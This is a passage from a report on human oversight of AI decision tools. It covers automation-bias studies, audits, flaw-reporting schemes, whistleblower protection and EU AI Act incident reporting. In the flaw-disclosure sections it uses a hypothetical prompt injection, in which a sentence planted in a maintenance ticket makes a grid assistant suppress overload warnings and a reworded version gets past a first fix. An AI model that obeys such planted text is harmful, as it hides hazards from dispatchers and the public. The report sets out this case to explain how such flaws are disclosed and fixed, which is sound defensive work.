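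Training does not remove the problem. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a trial of doctors who could consult ChatGPT, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 participants, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six invented cases in 75 minutes. Doctors who received unaltered advice scored 84.9%, and those whose advice contained serious errors in three cases scored 73.3%. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

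The trial measured how much worse doctors did when the AI's advice was wrong than when it was correct. It had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors would have done better alone. Its method would still suit an audit, because the researchers knew where the errors were, chose at random who would see them, and had three doctors grade the answers without knowing which group each came from.

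A warning at the right moment may help more than general training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors reviewed six cases, again with serious errors in three. Some also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than doctors without the warnings. However, the light could show green beside wrong advice if all the models made the same mistake.

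Experience seems to protect people somewhat from wrong AI advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists recommended the right next step for a breast-imaging case 84.0% of the time with correct AI estimates and 67.3% with wrong ones. Accuracy fell most among those early in their training. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment with larger effects, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

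Other results are much less alarming. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists made 5,264 observations with AI assistance. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and in 12 of those the pathologist adopted its error and did worse as a result. That is 0.2% of all observations, but 10% of those in which the AI was wrong. The total harm was small mainly because the AI rarely made mistakes. A less accurate model could do far more harm even if pathologists checked it equally well.

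In another pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), automation bias in its purest form occurred in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, although it may have led people to move further towards the wrong answer. The researchers caution that there may have been too few such cases to detect an effect of time pressure.

These percentages cannot be averaged into one rate of automation bias, because the experiments differed in how often the AI was wrong, how obvious its errors were, and whether they compared bad advice with good advice or with no advice. Volunteers answering a survey also have less at stake than a doctor treating a patient. The studies more consistently find that wrong advice makes trained people worse at tasks they could otherwise do, even when they are free to ignore it.

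Much of this research also doesn't establish whether people defer to machines in particular or to any confident suggestion. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment designed to distinguish the two. Education experts reviewed identical student work with a deliberately inaccurate score, which the researchers labelled as coming from either a person or AI. According to Monash University's *AI blind spot*, teachers deferred to AI output without questioning it enough and left errors uncorrected.

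### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty risk score

A software fault in Pennsylvania created a similar test with real cases. Staff on Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. From August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, and for the highest-risk cases they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that the tool had miscalculated some of its inputs, so staff had seen wrong scores, although most were close to the correct ones.

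*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen, using 11,802 calls from before and after the tool was introduced. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Staff had evidently noticed risks that the displayed score understated.

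Staff were less successful at catching exaggerated risks. They investigated 66% of all the calls that the tool marked for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those that it should not have marked. So they overrode false alarms more often than marked calls overall, but still followed most of them. Some of those investigations may have been sensible for reasons that the score did not cover.

Later outcomes support the screeners' judgement. When staff investigated a call that displayed a score of 11 to 15 but should have scored higher, social workers opened a case more than half the time, compared with 15% for other calls in that range. But selective labelling again limits this evidence, because nobody learned what a visit to the families that staff did not investigate would have found.

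De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the screeners did well because they could see the original administrative records, which were correct even when the tool's inputs were not, and because they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New staff who have always had a score might not do as well. About 45% of calls were investigated both before and after the tool was introduced, so the overall rate alone would not have shown the change in which families received a visit.

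### Judges and doctors who override often

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk assessment when they set bail and favoured release without money bail for defendants rated low or moderate risk. Megan Stevenson examined more than a million criminal cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). Judges changed how they set bail, but releases before trial increased only slightly, and within a few years judges had drifted back towards their earlier practices. Missed court dates and crime before trial also rose. After allowing for regional trends, Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention.

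Alex Albright studied overrides under the same law in a 2019 paper. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary, the racial gap in detention grew because judges in whiter counties followed the tool more, and because judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for black defendants than for white ones. The difference between counties may help reconcile Albright's result with Stevenson's, because Stevenson's adjustment removes differences between places. An auditor who looked only at a state-wide override rate would miss both patterns.

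Discretion may widen disparities when people follow advice selectively. According to a summary of *Human AI interactions in public sector decision making*, public-sector decision-makers in an experiment overrode algorithmic advice when other evidence contradicted it but were more willing to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no such difference in Allegheny County, where staff followed high scores for black and white children to a similar extent. Discretion evidently does not always widen disparities, so each organisation has to check its own decisions.

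Doctors override medication alerts far more often than most people override AI advice in experiments. These alerts appear when a doctor prescribes a drug that might interact with another or harm the patient, and most are based on fixed rules. Poly and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46% to 96%. The share of overrides that reviewers considered appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%.

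Nanji and colleagues (2018) examined which overrides of medication alerts were appropriate at one American hospital. Doctors overrode 73% of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. Reviewers considered 98% of overrides appropriate for duplicate-drug alerts, but only 2% for alerts that suggested a different drug or dose because of poor kidney function. The hospital could safely switch off many duplicate-drug alerts. Trying to lower the override rate for all alerts at once would push doctors to obey thousands of useless warnings and might not protect patients with poor kidney function.

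### Green's argument against oversight as a safeguard

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies that require a person to oversee government algorithms (*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, 2022). His first objection is that the evidence suggests people cannot do what these policies expect of them. They often fail to recognise bad advice, and giving them explanations or the right to override does not reliably help.

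His second objection is that such policies can legitimise flawed tools. An agency whose risk score is too inaccurate to use alone can promise that an official will check it. The promise makes the tool acceptable to lawmakers and the public, although nobody has shown that the official can catch the tool's errors. When something goes wrong, the agency and the provider can blame the official.

Green would first require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and then to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would review the justification and the evidence before the agency could go ahead. He doesn't want agencies to remove the person and automate the decision.

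De-Arteaga and colleagues provide the best empirical reply to Green's first objection, because the screeners they studied caught many errors in real work. They conclude that letting people override a machine can limit the harm from its errors. But they attribute the result to the screeners' independent information and prior experience. This explanation also supports Green's proposal, because an agency could check whether its staff have both before relying on them.

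Others would keep human oversight but design it better. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* recommends that agencies test whether officials can still detect failures after repeated exposure to a tool, and then monitor them for over-reliance. This recommendation is similar to Green's demand for evidence, but it assumes that the agency will use the tool. Financial regulators also have doubts about human oversight. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important.

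Another defence of human review is that someone who loses a benefit may reasonably want a person to hear their explanation, even if that person makes as many mistakes as the software. Green's argument is compatible with such a hearing, but an agency that offers one for this reason should not also claim that the hearing makes the algorithm safe.

In practice, the tests before use that Green proposes cannot cover everything. An agency can measure how officials respond to 50 seeded errors, but it can't easily reproduce the workload they will have two years later or faults nobody thought to seed, so it would still need to audit real decisions. Green's argument is strongest against policies that require neither tests nor audits. Article 14 of the AI Act comes close to being such a policy, because it sets no rate at which overseers must catch a system's errors.

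### Performance targets and nH Predict

Even an operator who can spot a bad recommendation may have good reason to follow it. The American health insurer UnitedHealth used nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth, to predict how long older patients would need nursing home care after leaving hospital. The tool compared each patient with a database of about six million earlier patients.

Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported in *STAT* in November 2023 that naviHealth's managers had set employees a target for 2022 of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the length the tool predicted, then narrowed it to 1% for 2023. On an average stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Employees told the reporters that those who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal, even if they thought a patient needed more time.

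With such a target, a low override rate doesn't show whether the predictions are good. A case manager who thinks a patient should be discharged later than predicted may record agreement anyway, to avoid missing the target and losing their job. The tool would then look accurate in the records because employees had helped to bring about the lengths of stay it predicted. Auditors therefore need to see employees' targets, bonuses and disciplinary records as well as the override logs.

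The same month, patients' families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota (*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*). Their complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed, and that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide to the care a patient may need. In February 2025 the judge let the contract claims proceed and dismissed the others. At that stage a judge takes the complaint's allegations as true, so the ruling does not confirm them.

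The two percentages also show why appeals are a poor substitute for an audit. If 0.2% of 100,000 denials were appealed, there would be 200 appeals, and 180 or more would succeed. Nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. Patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than average, or relatives with the time to help them. Blind review of a random sample of a few hundred unappealed denials could give a much better estimate of their error rate.

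### Who should carry out the audit

A company that sets such a target is poorly placed to audit its effects, because the auditors would have to criticise the managers who pay them. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) explain in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders tend to distrust internal audits partly for this reason. Organisations carry them out in different ways and rarely publish the results. However, internal auditors know the work, have access to the records, and can find problems early enough to fix them cheaply.

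External auditors can be accounting or certification firms, researchers, civil-society groups or public bodies. Verma and colleagues expect more objective findings from them but warn that remedies can come late if they examine a system only after its release. External auditors also depend on good documentation, which hurried developers often treat as optional. AI auditing has few agreed measures or tools, so two competent firms could examine the same control room and reach different conclusions.

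A client can also undermine an outside auditor's independence. If the grid company selects the 150 acceptances, it can leave out the embarrassing ones. If it can end the contract or block publication, the auditor has a reason to soften its findings. The audit would be more independent if the auditor drew the sample from the full log, checked that log against a hash held elsewhere, chose the blind reviewers, and sent the findings to the regulator as well as the company. Company staff could still review a few cases every week, and the auditor could re-examine some of those reviews each year.

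European law does not currently provide this for most high-risk systems. Under the AI Act, providers assess most Annex III systems themselves before sale, and an independent assessor, called a notified body, takes part mainly for biometric systems. Either way, the assessment covers the provider's product and its documentation, not how well a particular grid company's dispatchers catch bad advice when they are busy.

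New York City has required independent audits of some automated hiring tools since 2023. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study and found published audits from only 18, partly because employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tool. The required audit compares how often a tool selects or favourably scores people of different sexes and ethnic groups. It doesn't cover how often recruiters override the tool or whom they favour when they do.

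## How should vulnerabilities, risks and biases be reported?

Auditors may examine a control room only once or twice a year, so the people who work there or are affected by its decisions may notice a fault in the AI system months before an audit. A flaw report is a notice that the system has a vulnerability, risk or bias, whether or not anyone has been harmed. The European assessment list includes a question about whether organisations have a process for such reports but doesn't describe one. The three kinds of flaw need different handling, because publishing a vulnerability early can help an attacker, while keeping a near miss secret leaves other control rooms exposed to the same hazard.

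### Three kinds of flaw

Carnegie Mellon University's *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021) defines a vulnerability as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. For example, if a sentence planted in a maintenance ticket could make the grid assistant suppress an overload warning, anyone who can file a ticket could hide an overload from the dispatcher.

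Unlike a vulnerability, a risk needs no attacker. Suppose that on 29 November 2027, six weeks before the outage in the grid case, a dispatcher at a neighbouring company accepts the same assistant's recommendation to split a busbar. A technician phones to say that the switch stuck in a test the day before, so the dispatcher cancels the split and cuts generation in time. Nobody loses power or has broken a rule, but the near miss reveals that the assistant lacks information about which switches work.

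A bias is a systematic and unjustified difference in how the system treats groups of people. It is rarely visible in a single case. If a benefits tool marks a claimant for a fraud check, the claimant can't tell whether it would have marked someone born elsewhere. Suppose an advice charity notices that 18 of its 30 marked clients were born abroad. That is a reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence of bias, because many of the charity's clients may have been born abroad.

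| | Vulnerability | Risk | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely reporter | Security researcher | Human operator | Charity, union, auditor or affected person |
| Evidence | Steps that reproduce the fault on a known version | An account of one event, linked to its record if possible | Counts for each group, including the cases the tool did not mark |
| First recipient | Provider's security team, or an outside coordinator | Employer's safety team, or an independent body | Deployer, which holds the decisions, with a regulator as the alternative |
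| Time to publication | After a fix or an agreed deadline, often 45 to 90 days | Days, without names | A prompt notice of the inquiry, then figures after some months |

People who report a problem should not have to classify it as a vulnerability, risk or bias. A dispatcher who notices a missing warning can't know whether someone planted text in a ticket or the software has an ordinary bug. The people who receive the report should keep the details confidential until they have ruled out an attack.

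### From intake to closure

The reporting form should be short. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, deliberately required few fields in its form for sharing AI incidents, according to IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024). A dispatcher could give the system's name, the identifier of the decision record and a few sentences describing the problem, and staff could phone the dispatcher for other details.

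Making it easy to report problems also attracts bad reports. Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026) describes software developers struggling with a deluge of vulnerability reports, some completely inaccurate. An organisation that opens a reporting channel therefore needs people with the time and knowledge to sort the reports. They should acknowledge each one within a few days and give the reporter a reference number.

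Triage, the sorting of reports by urgency, depends on a flaw's severity (the worst harm that could plausibly follow) and its reach (the number of decisions and deployers it affects). A moderate flaw in a scan-reading tool at 200 hospitals may deserve attention before a serious one in a single test installation. Multiplying the two scores can give a rare but deadly flaw a low priority, so any flaw that could kill someone should be urgent whatever its reach.

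Each report needs a named owner with a deadline and the authority to make changes. Otherwise the provider can blame the deployer's settings while the deployer waits for an update. The provider must also warn other deployers, because it has the customer list and the company that found the flaw usually doesn't. A grid company, for example, can put this duty into its contract with the provider.

The owner closes the report by fixing the problem or declining to. Declining can be right, for instance if the proposed fix would create a worse fault, but the owner should explain why in writing and tell the reporter where to appeal. The reporter should get an answer either way, because people who hear nothing tend to stop reporting.

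In the example of the planted maintenance ticket, a security researcher reports the flaw to the provider on 1 March. The provider reproduces it on version 3.2, which 11 grid companies use, and makes the head of its language team responsible for it. On 3 March it tells all 11 companies to stop the assistant from reading tickets, without revealing the planted sentence. An update on 12 April blocks that sentence, but the researcher gets a reworded one past it. A second update on 10 May blocks both, and the provider publishes the flaw on 30 May, 90 days after the report.

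A report of the neighbouring dispatcher's near miss can reach others faster. The company's safety team receives the report on 30 November, removes the dispatcher's name and sends it to the provider. Within a week, the provider warns every grid company that the assistant has no data on the condition of switches. It declines to connect the assistant to maintenance databases before spring, because some are out of date and could show a broken switch as working. Instead, it adds a reminder to the screen, and the safety team explains the decision to the dispatcher. With that warning, the company in the main case might have told its dispatchers about the stuck switch at substation B before 10 January.

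The charity's report takes longest, because the agency has to examine thousands of claims. Its tool has marked 12% of claims from people born abroad and 6% of the rest. This could reflect a real difference in how many claims contain errors, so reviewers check 200 marked claims from each group. They find errors in 10% of those from people born abroad and 20% of the others, which suggests that the tool marks people born abroad on weaker evidence. The agency's head of claims, who is responsible for the report, suspends the marks, warns other agencies that use the tool and asks its provider to correct it. Four months after the report, the agency publishes the figures and sends the charity a full answer.

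### The US Aviation Safety Reporting System

Aviation has half a century of experience with near-miss reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the system to TWA Flight 514, which hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington in December 1974 after the crew misunderstood a clearance. All 92 people on board died (Hooey, 2021, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*). Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

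The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, set up the reporting programme in 1975. It soon asked NASA to receive the reports, because it expected people to submit more of them if a separate body protected their identities. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes this arrangement. NASA bars its analysts from working for the FAA or an airline while they work on the system.

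Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They may phone the reporter for details. They then remove everything that could identify the people involved, and NASA destroys the original report. NASA time-stamps the strip with the reporter's name and returns it without keeping a copy, so the reporter holds the only proof of filing.

The reporter may need that proof. The FAA may not use a report in enforcement, but it can still pursue a violation that it learns of from another source. It can then find that the person broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if:

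- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence;
- the FAA had not found the person in violation in the previous five years;
- the person reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

NASA forwards reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names included. Under similar rules, the neighbouring dispatcher could safely report the cancelled split. But if the scheme treated an outage as an accident, the dispatcher in the main case would not have the same protection after 20,000 customers lost power.

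NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard, so it sends an alert to an organisation that can. After a 2023 alert about markings at Los Angeles airport, a representative replied that the airport would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge, even though the area met the standards. An inspector looking for violations would have had no grounds to require the change.

The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. NASA says the system now usually receives more than 10,000 a month and has received over 2.3 million in total, although it received only 8,846 in February 2026, when it issued 36 alerts. In its *Supporting Statement*, NASA expected 126,000 aviation reports in 2025 and put the contract for processing them at roughly $3 million a year, or about $24 a report.

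Airlines forward 85% of those reports from their own systems, so most come from people who told their employer first. If the power or hospital sector set up an independent recipient without also encouraging employers to forward reports, that recipient might get far fewer.

The reports have weaknesses as data. Nobody investigates whether they are accurate unless they lead to alerts. The FAA gives the example of clear-air turbulence, where even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped often differ considerably from the flight recorder's data. Some people may report mainly to reduce the consequences of breaking a rule, although the FAA thinks this is becoming rarer.

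People also choose whether to report, so the FAA warns against using the reports to measure how common a problem is or whether it is growing. Intake fell by 39% from 2019 to 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. Controllers filed only 3% of the reports in February 2026, but they have their own programme. The searchable database narrows the sample further, because less than 20% of reports reach it, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

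A fall in reports is just as hard to interpret in a smaller scheme. Reports to the Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) dropped from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) lists the time of year, better safety and lower participation as possible reasons. A hospital that sets its doctors a target of fewer flaw reports could meet it by discouraging reporting.

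NASA concedes that nobody can count the accidents the system has prevented. The better evidence that the system works is the list of specific hazards people corrected after an alert.

### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Software security uses a routine called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately, and the two agree on when to publish. The vendor reproduces the flaw, issues a fix and publishes a notice, usually with an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list so that everyone can refer to the flaw in the same way. If several vendors are affected, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University contacts them. A deadline keeps vendors from delaying indefinitely. CERT/CC has long used 45 days, and Google's Project Zero uses 90.

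*Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration requires medical device companies to run disclosure programmes, so some medical AI already comes under this routine. The routine would also suit the planted ticket, but only partly, because AI flaws can be harder to fix. A programmer can often repair ordinary software by changing a few lines, whereas an AI provider may have to filter inputs or retrain a model, and can rarely be sure that no rewording of the attack still works.

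Deployers also find it harder to tell whether a vulnerability affects them. With ordinary software, they can often check the version number. *Securing AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that machine-learning systems are more likely to be tailored to their users, so a defender may have to try the attack to find out. It recommends more working demonstrations and more effort to inform users as well as vendors. Working demonstrations also help attackers, so the provider should give them to deployers in confidence before publishing anything.

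The routine works least well for bias, because competent people can disagree about whether a difference between groups is unfair, even when they agree that a planted sentence suppresses a warning. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* proposes a wider process, coordinated flaw disclosure, in which an independent panel would settle disputes over whether something counts as a flaw. Confidentiality is also less useful for bias, because attackers gain little from learning that a benefits tool is biased, while claimants need to know so that they can challenge its decisions.

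### Proposals for AI flaw disclosure, and what has followed

Longpre and colleagues set out a fuller plan in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper on general-purpose AI, meaning models that people can adapt to many tasks. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, Longpre says the infrastructure for fixing flaws at AI companies lags far behind that of cybersecurity. The researchers wanted outsiders to report flaws in a standard form, so that recipients can compare and check them. They wanted providers to run disclosure programmes that protect researchers from lawsuits and account bans, because terms of service often prohibit the tests that reveal flaws. They also wanted shared infrastructure to send each report to every affected provider.

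In February 2025, the Stanford HAI policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer of foundation models offered outside evaluators comprehensive protection. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, introduced a standard promise that its customers can adopt. Adopters agree not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to waive some terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else sues them. The promise covers only systems that the adopter owns or controls, so a grid company could not use it to authorise tests on its provider's model.

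The largest laboratories have kept more control. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, OpenAI selects members of its testing network from applicants and decides what work to give them. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities but requires them to notify the company first and asks to coordinate the timing. A laboratory has good reason to want notice before anyone publishes a working attack, but a researcher who depends on the company for access or permission may hesitate to report something embarrassing.

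The design of systems for distributing flaw reports has advanced further than their use. In July 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system for general-purpose AI (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). Users fill in one form to produce a machine-readable report, which they can keep or send to developers, security agencies, coordinators and databases of their choice. The accompanying paper, *FLARE-AI* (2026), found that flaws often involve several AI systems but that reports rarely go beyond the first recipient. The system therefore adds the relevant organisations to the recipient list automatically if the user names a model.

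One of the links is to CERT/CC, whose experts can contact affected vendors and issue CVE identifiers, as Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains. At its release, FLARE-AI delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. FLARE-AI would help with the planted ticket only if the weakness lay in a general-purpose model under the grid assistant. It would not by itself reach the 11 grid companies, which only the provider can list.

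The US government has not yet set up a comparable system by law. In June 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) was considering H.R. 9333, a bill that would create guidelines for reporting and tracking AI flaws and a national database of them. The committee approved a related bill in September 2024, but it never became law. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* reports that the CVE programme, which the government funds, expects AI companies to take a larger part. It also reports that 50,000 to 70,000 new CVE entries are expected in 2026, so AI flaws will compete for attention with many others.

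### Protection for employees who report

Outside researchers who report problems with an AI system risk being sued or losing their accounts, and employees risk losing their jobs. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who was leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing put nearly $2 million of his equity at stake. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) use his case to argue that ordinary whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct, is a poor fit for AI dangers that no law yet forbids.

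The EU's 2019 Whistleblowing Directive protects people who report breaches of listed areas of EU law, and since 2 August 2026 it has explicitly covered the AI Act. Koivula and Koch explain that the directive protects contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers as well as employees. They can report inside the organisation or to an authority, and in some circumstances, such as an urgent danger to the public, they can go public.

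Because the high-risk duties are postponed until December 2027, a dispatcher who reports today that the grid assistant keeps no logs is not reporting a breach of Article 12. The dispatcher may still have protection if the matter also falls under another listed area, and the law firm Kinstellar mentions product safety, data protection and security. The near miss with the stuck switch may not involve a breach of any law, now or later, so the Directive may not protect the person who reports it.

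The Commission's AI Office also has an online channel that accepts anonymous reports. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days, say within 14 whether it can handle the case, and give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. But the channel is for people with a professional connection to providers of general-purpose models, or of the limited set of AI systems that the Office supervises, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Most dispatchers and doctors would have to go to their employer or a national authority.

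The United States still had no federal whistleblower law specific to AI in early October 2026. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with bipartisan support, would protect current and former employees and contractors of AI companies who report violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger from AI, even if that danger is not illegal. The bill defines "AI security vulnerability" more narrowly than usual, as a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI technology, so the planted ticket would probably have to qualify under another heading. Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it remained pending, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

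California has protected some employees of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most computationally demanding models, since January 2026. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists the main provisions, including an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee makes out a case of retaliation, the company must prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions. The protection covers only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. An engineer on another team who discovers such a risk may not be covered, and a nurse at a hospital that uses the model would not be.

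New York's attorney general invited AI workers in September 2026 to report unsafe or illegal practices, anonymously if they wished (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026)). The state's general labour law already forbids employers to retaliate against workers who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. The Federal Railroad Safety Act likewise protects railway workers who report hazardous conditions in good faith. Both laws can protect warnings about practices that are dangerous but legal, and a dispatcher needs that protection more than protection limited to reporting breaches of an AI statute.

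### Blame-free reports and disciplinary records

A report of a near miss often contains an admission, such as that the neighbouring dispatcher accepted the split without asking about the switch. If a manager can punish the dispatcher for that, the next one may keep quiet, and the company may not learn of the gap until a line trips. But an employer can't promise never to discipline anyone. A radiologist who signs off scans without opening them endangers patients, and the hospital must be able to act on it.

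Under the "just culture" principle in European aviation law, staff should not face punishment for actions in keeping with their training and experience, but they remain answerable for gross negligence and wilful violations. Somebody has to decide which of these a case involves, and if the manager who set the workload decides alone, staff have little reason to trust that they will be protected. In the safety action programmes that American airlines run under the FAA's *AC 120-66C* (2020), a committee usually made up of the company, the union and the FAA reviews each report.

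Detailed logs make the compromise harder to keep. A company that logs 12 fields for every decision often has evidence of a mistake before anyone reports it. Promising only not to use the report gives employees little protection, because a manager can find the same mistake in the log. The FAA's waiver of penalties is more useful here than its ban on using reports, since a pilot who reports in time can avoid a fine even if the FAA learned of the violation from another source. A grid company could similarly waive penalties for any dispatcher who reports an honest mistake within 10 days, even if the log also shows it.

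The FAA's waiver limits only the FAA's own actions, but a dispatcher may be more afraid of their employer. NASA's parallel system for railways is closer to what a control room needs, because agreements between the railway companies and their regulator can also protect people who report from action by their employer.

Logs also weaken anonymity, because anyone with access to them could identify the neighbouring dispatcher from the date and the substation. An independent recipient could remove those details and tell the provider only that the assistant had recommended a split at a switch that had failed a test. The provider could then add a reminder to the screen but couldn't find the case and rerun it. If a flaw is serious enough to require a rerun, the recipient could ask the dispatcher for permission to pass on more.

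Lawyers for injured people will also want the reports. In American health care, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 keeps most reports to recognised patient safety organisations out of court but leaves the original medical records available. Similar rules for AI could protect near-miss reports and leave audit trails open to courts. A patient could fairly object that the report might be the only proof that a hospital knew about a flaw and kept using the tool. Courts should therefore be able to see the hospital's dated notice to the provider, with the reporter's name removed, to find out when the hospital knew.

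## When must an incident be reported to an authority?

Flaw reports are mostly voluntary, and people can file them before anyone is hurt. But if an AI system contributes to a death or another grave harm, Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to report it to a public authority within days, even if a person made the final decision. The duty covers only high-risk systems and will have little practical effect before December 2027. Until then, hospitals and grid companies report under the laws of their own sectors, and developers of the most capable general-purpose models report under a different part of the Act.

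### Who must report, and how quickly

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, the provider reports to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale, in the country where the incident occurred. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
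- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

| Type of incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement, roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's shared interests in several member states | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
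| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

These deadlines are outer limits. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. It can send an incomplete report first and add the rest later. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

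Suppose an ambulance service buys a new AI tool in 2028 to rank emergency calls. The tool gives a man with a ruptured artery a low priority, the call handler accepts the ranking, and the man dies. The service notices the connection on 1 March and tells the provider on 2 March, so the provider must report the incident by 12 March at the latest. The deadline could instead be 11 March, because under Article 73 the reporting period can also start when the deployer (here, the ambulance service) becomes aware, "where applicable", and the article doesn't explain when that condition applies.

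The provider may not know about the death until the ambulance service reports it. Article 26 therefore requires deployers to inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authority. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's obligations. A small ambulance service could then have to investigate software it can't inspect. The call handler has no duty under these articles to notify the authority, so reporting may depend on whether staff feel safe telling their employer.

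It is harder to judge whether a breach of fundamental rights must be reported than whether a death must be. The Act does not require such a breach to be "serious", but the Commission would limit reports to significant interference on a large scale, so that authorities don't receive too many minor cases. Wrongly marking one claimant for a fraud check would probably not count, but a tool that marked people born abroad twice as often as others, on weaker evidence, probably would.

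### Investigating without destroying the evidence

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the AI system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. The Act does not require the authority's permission, so a provider can notify the authority of a dangerous fault and repair it on the same day.

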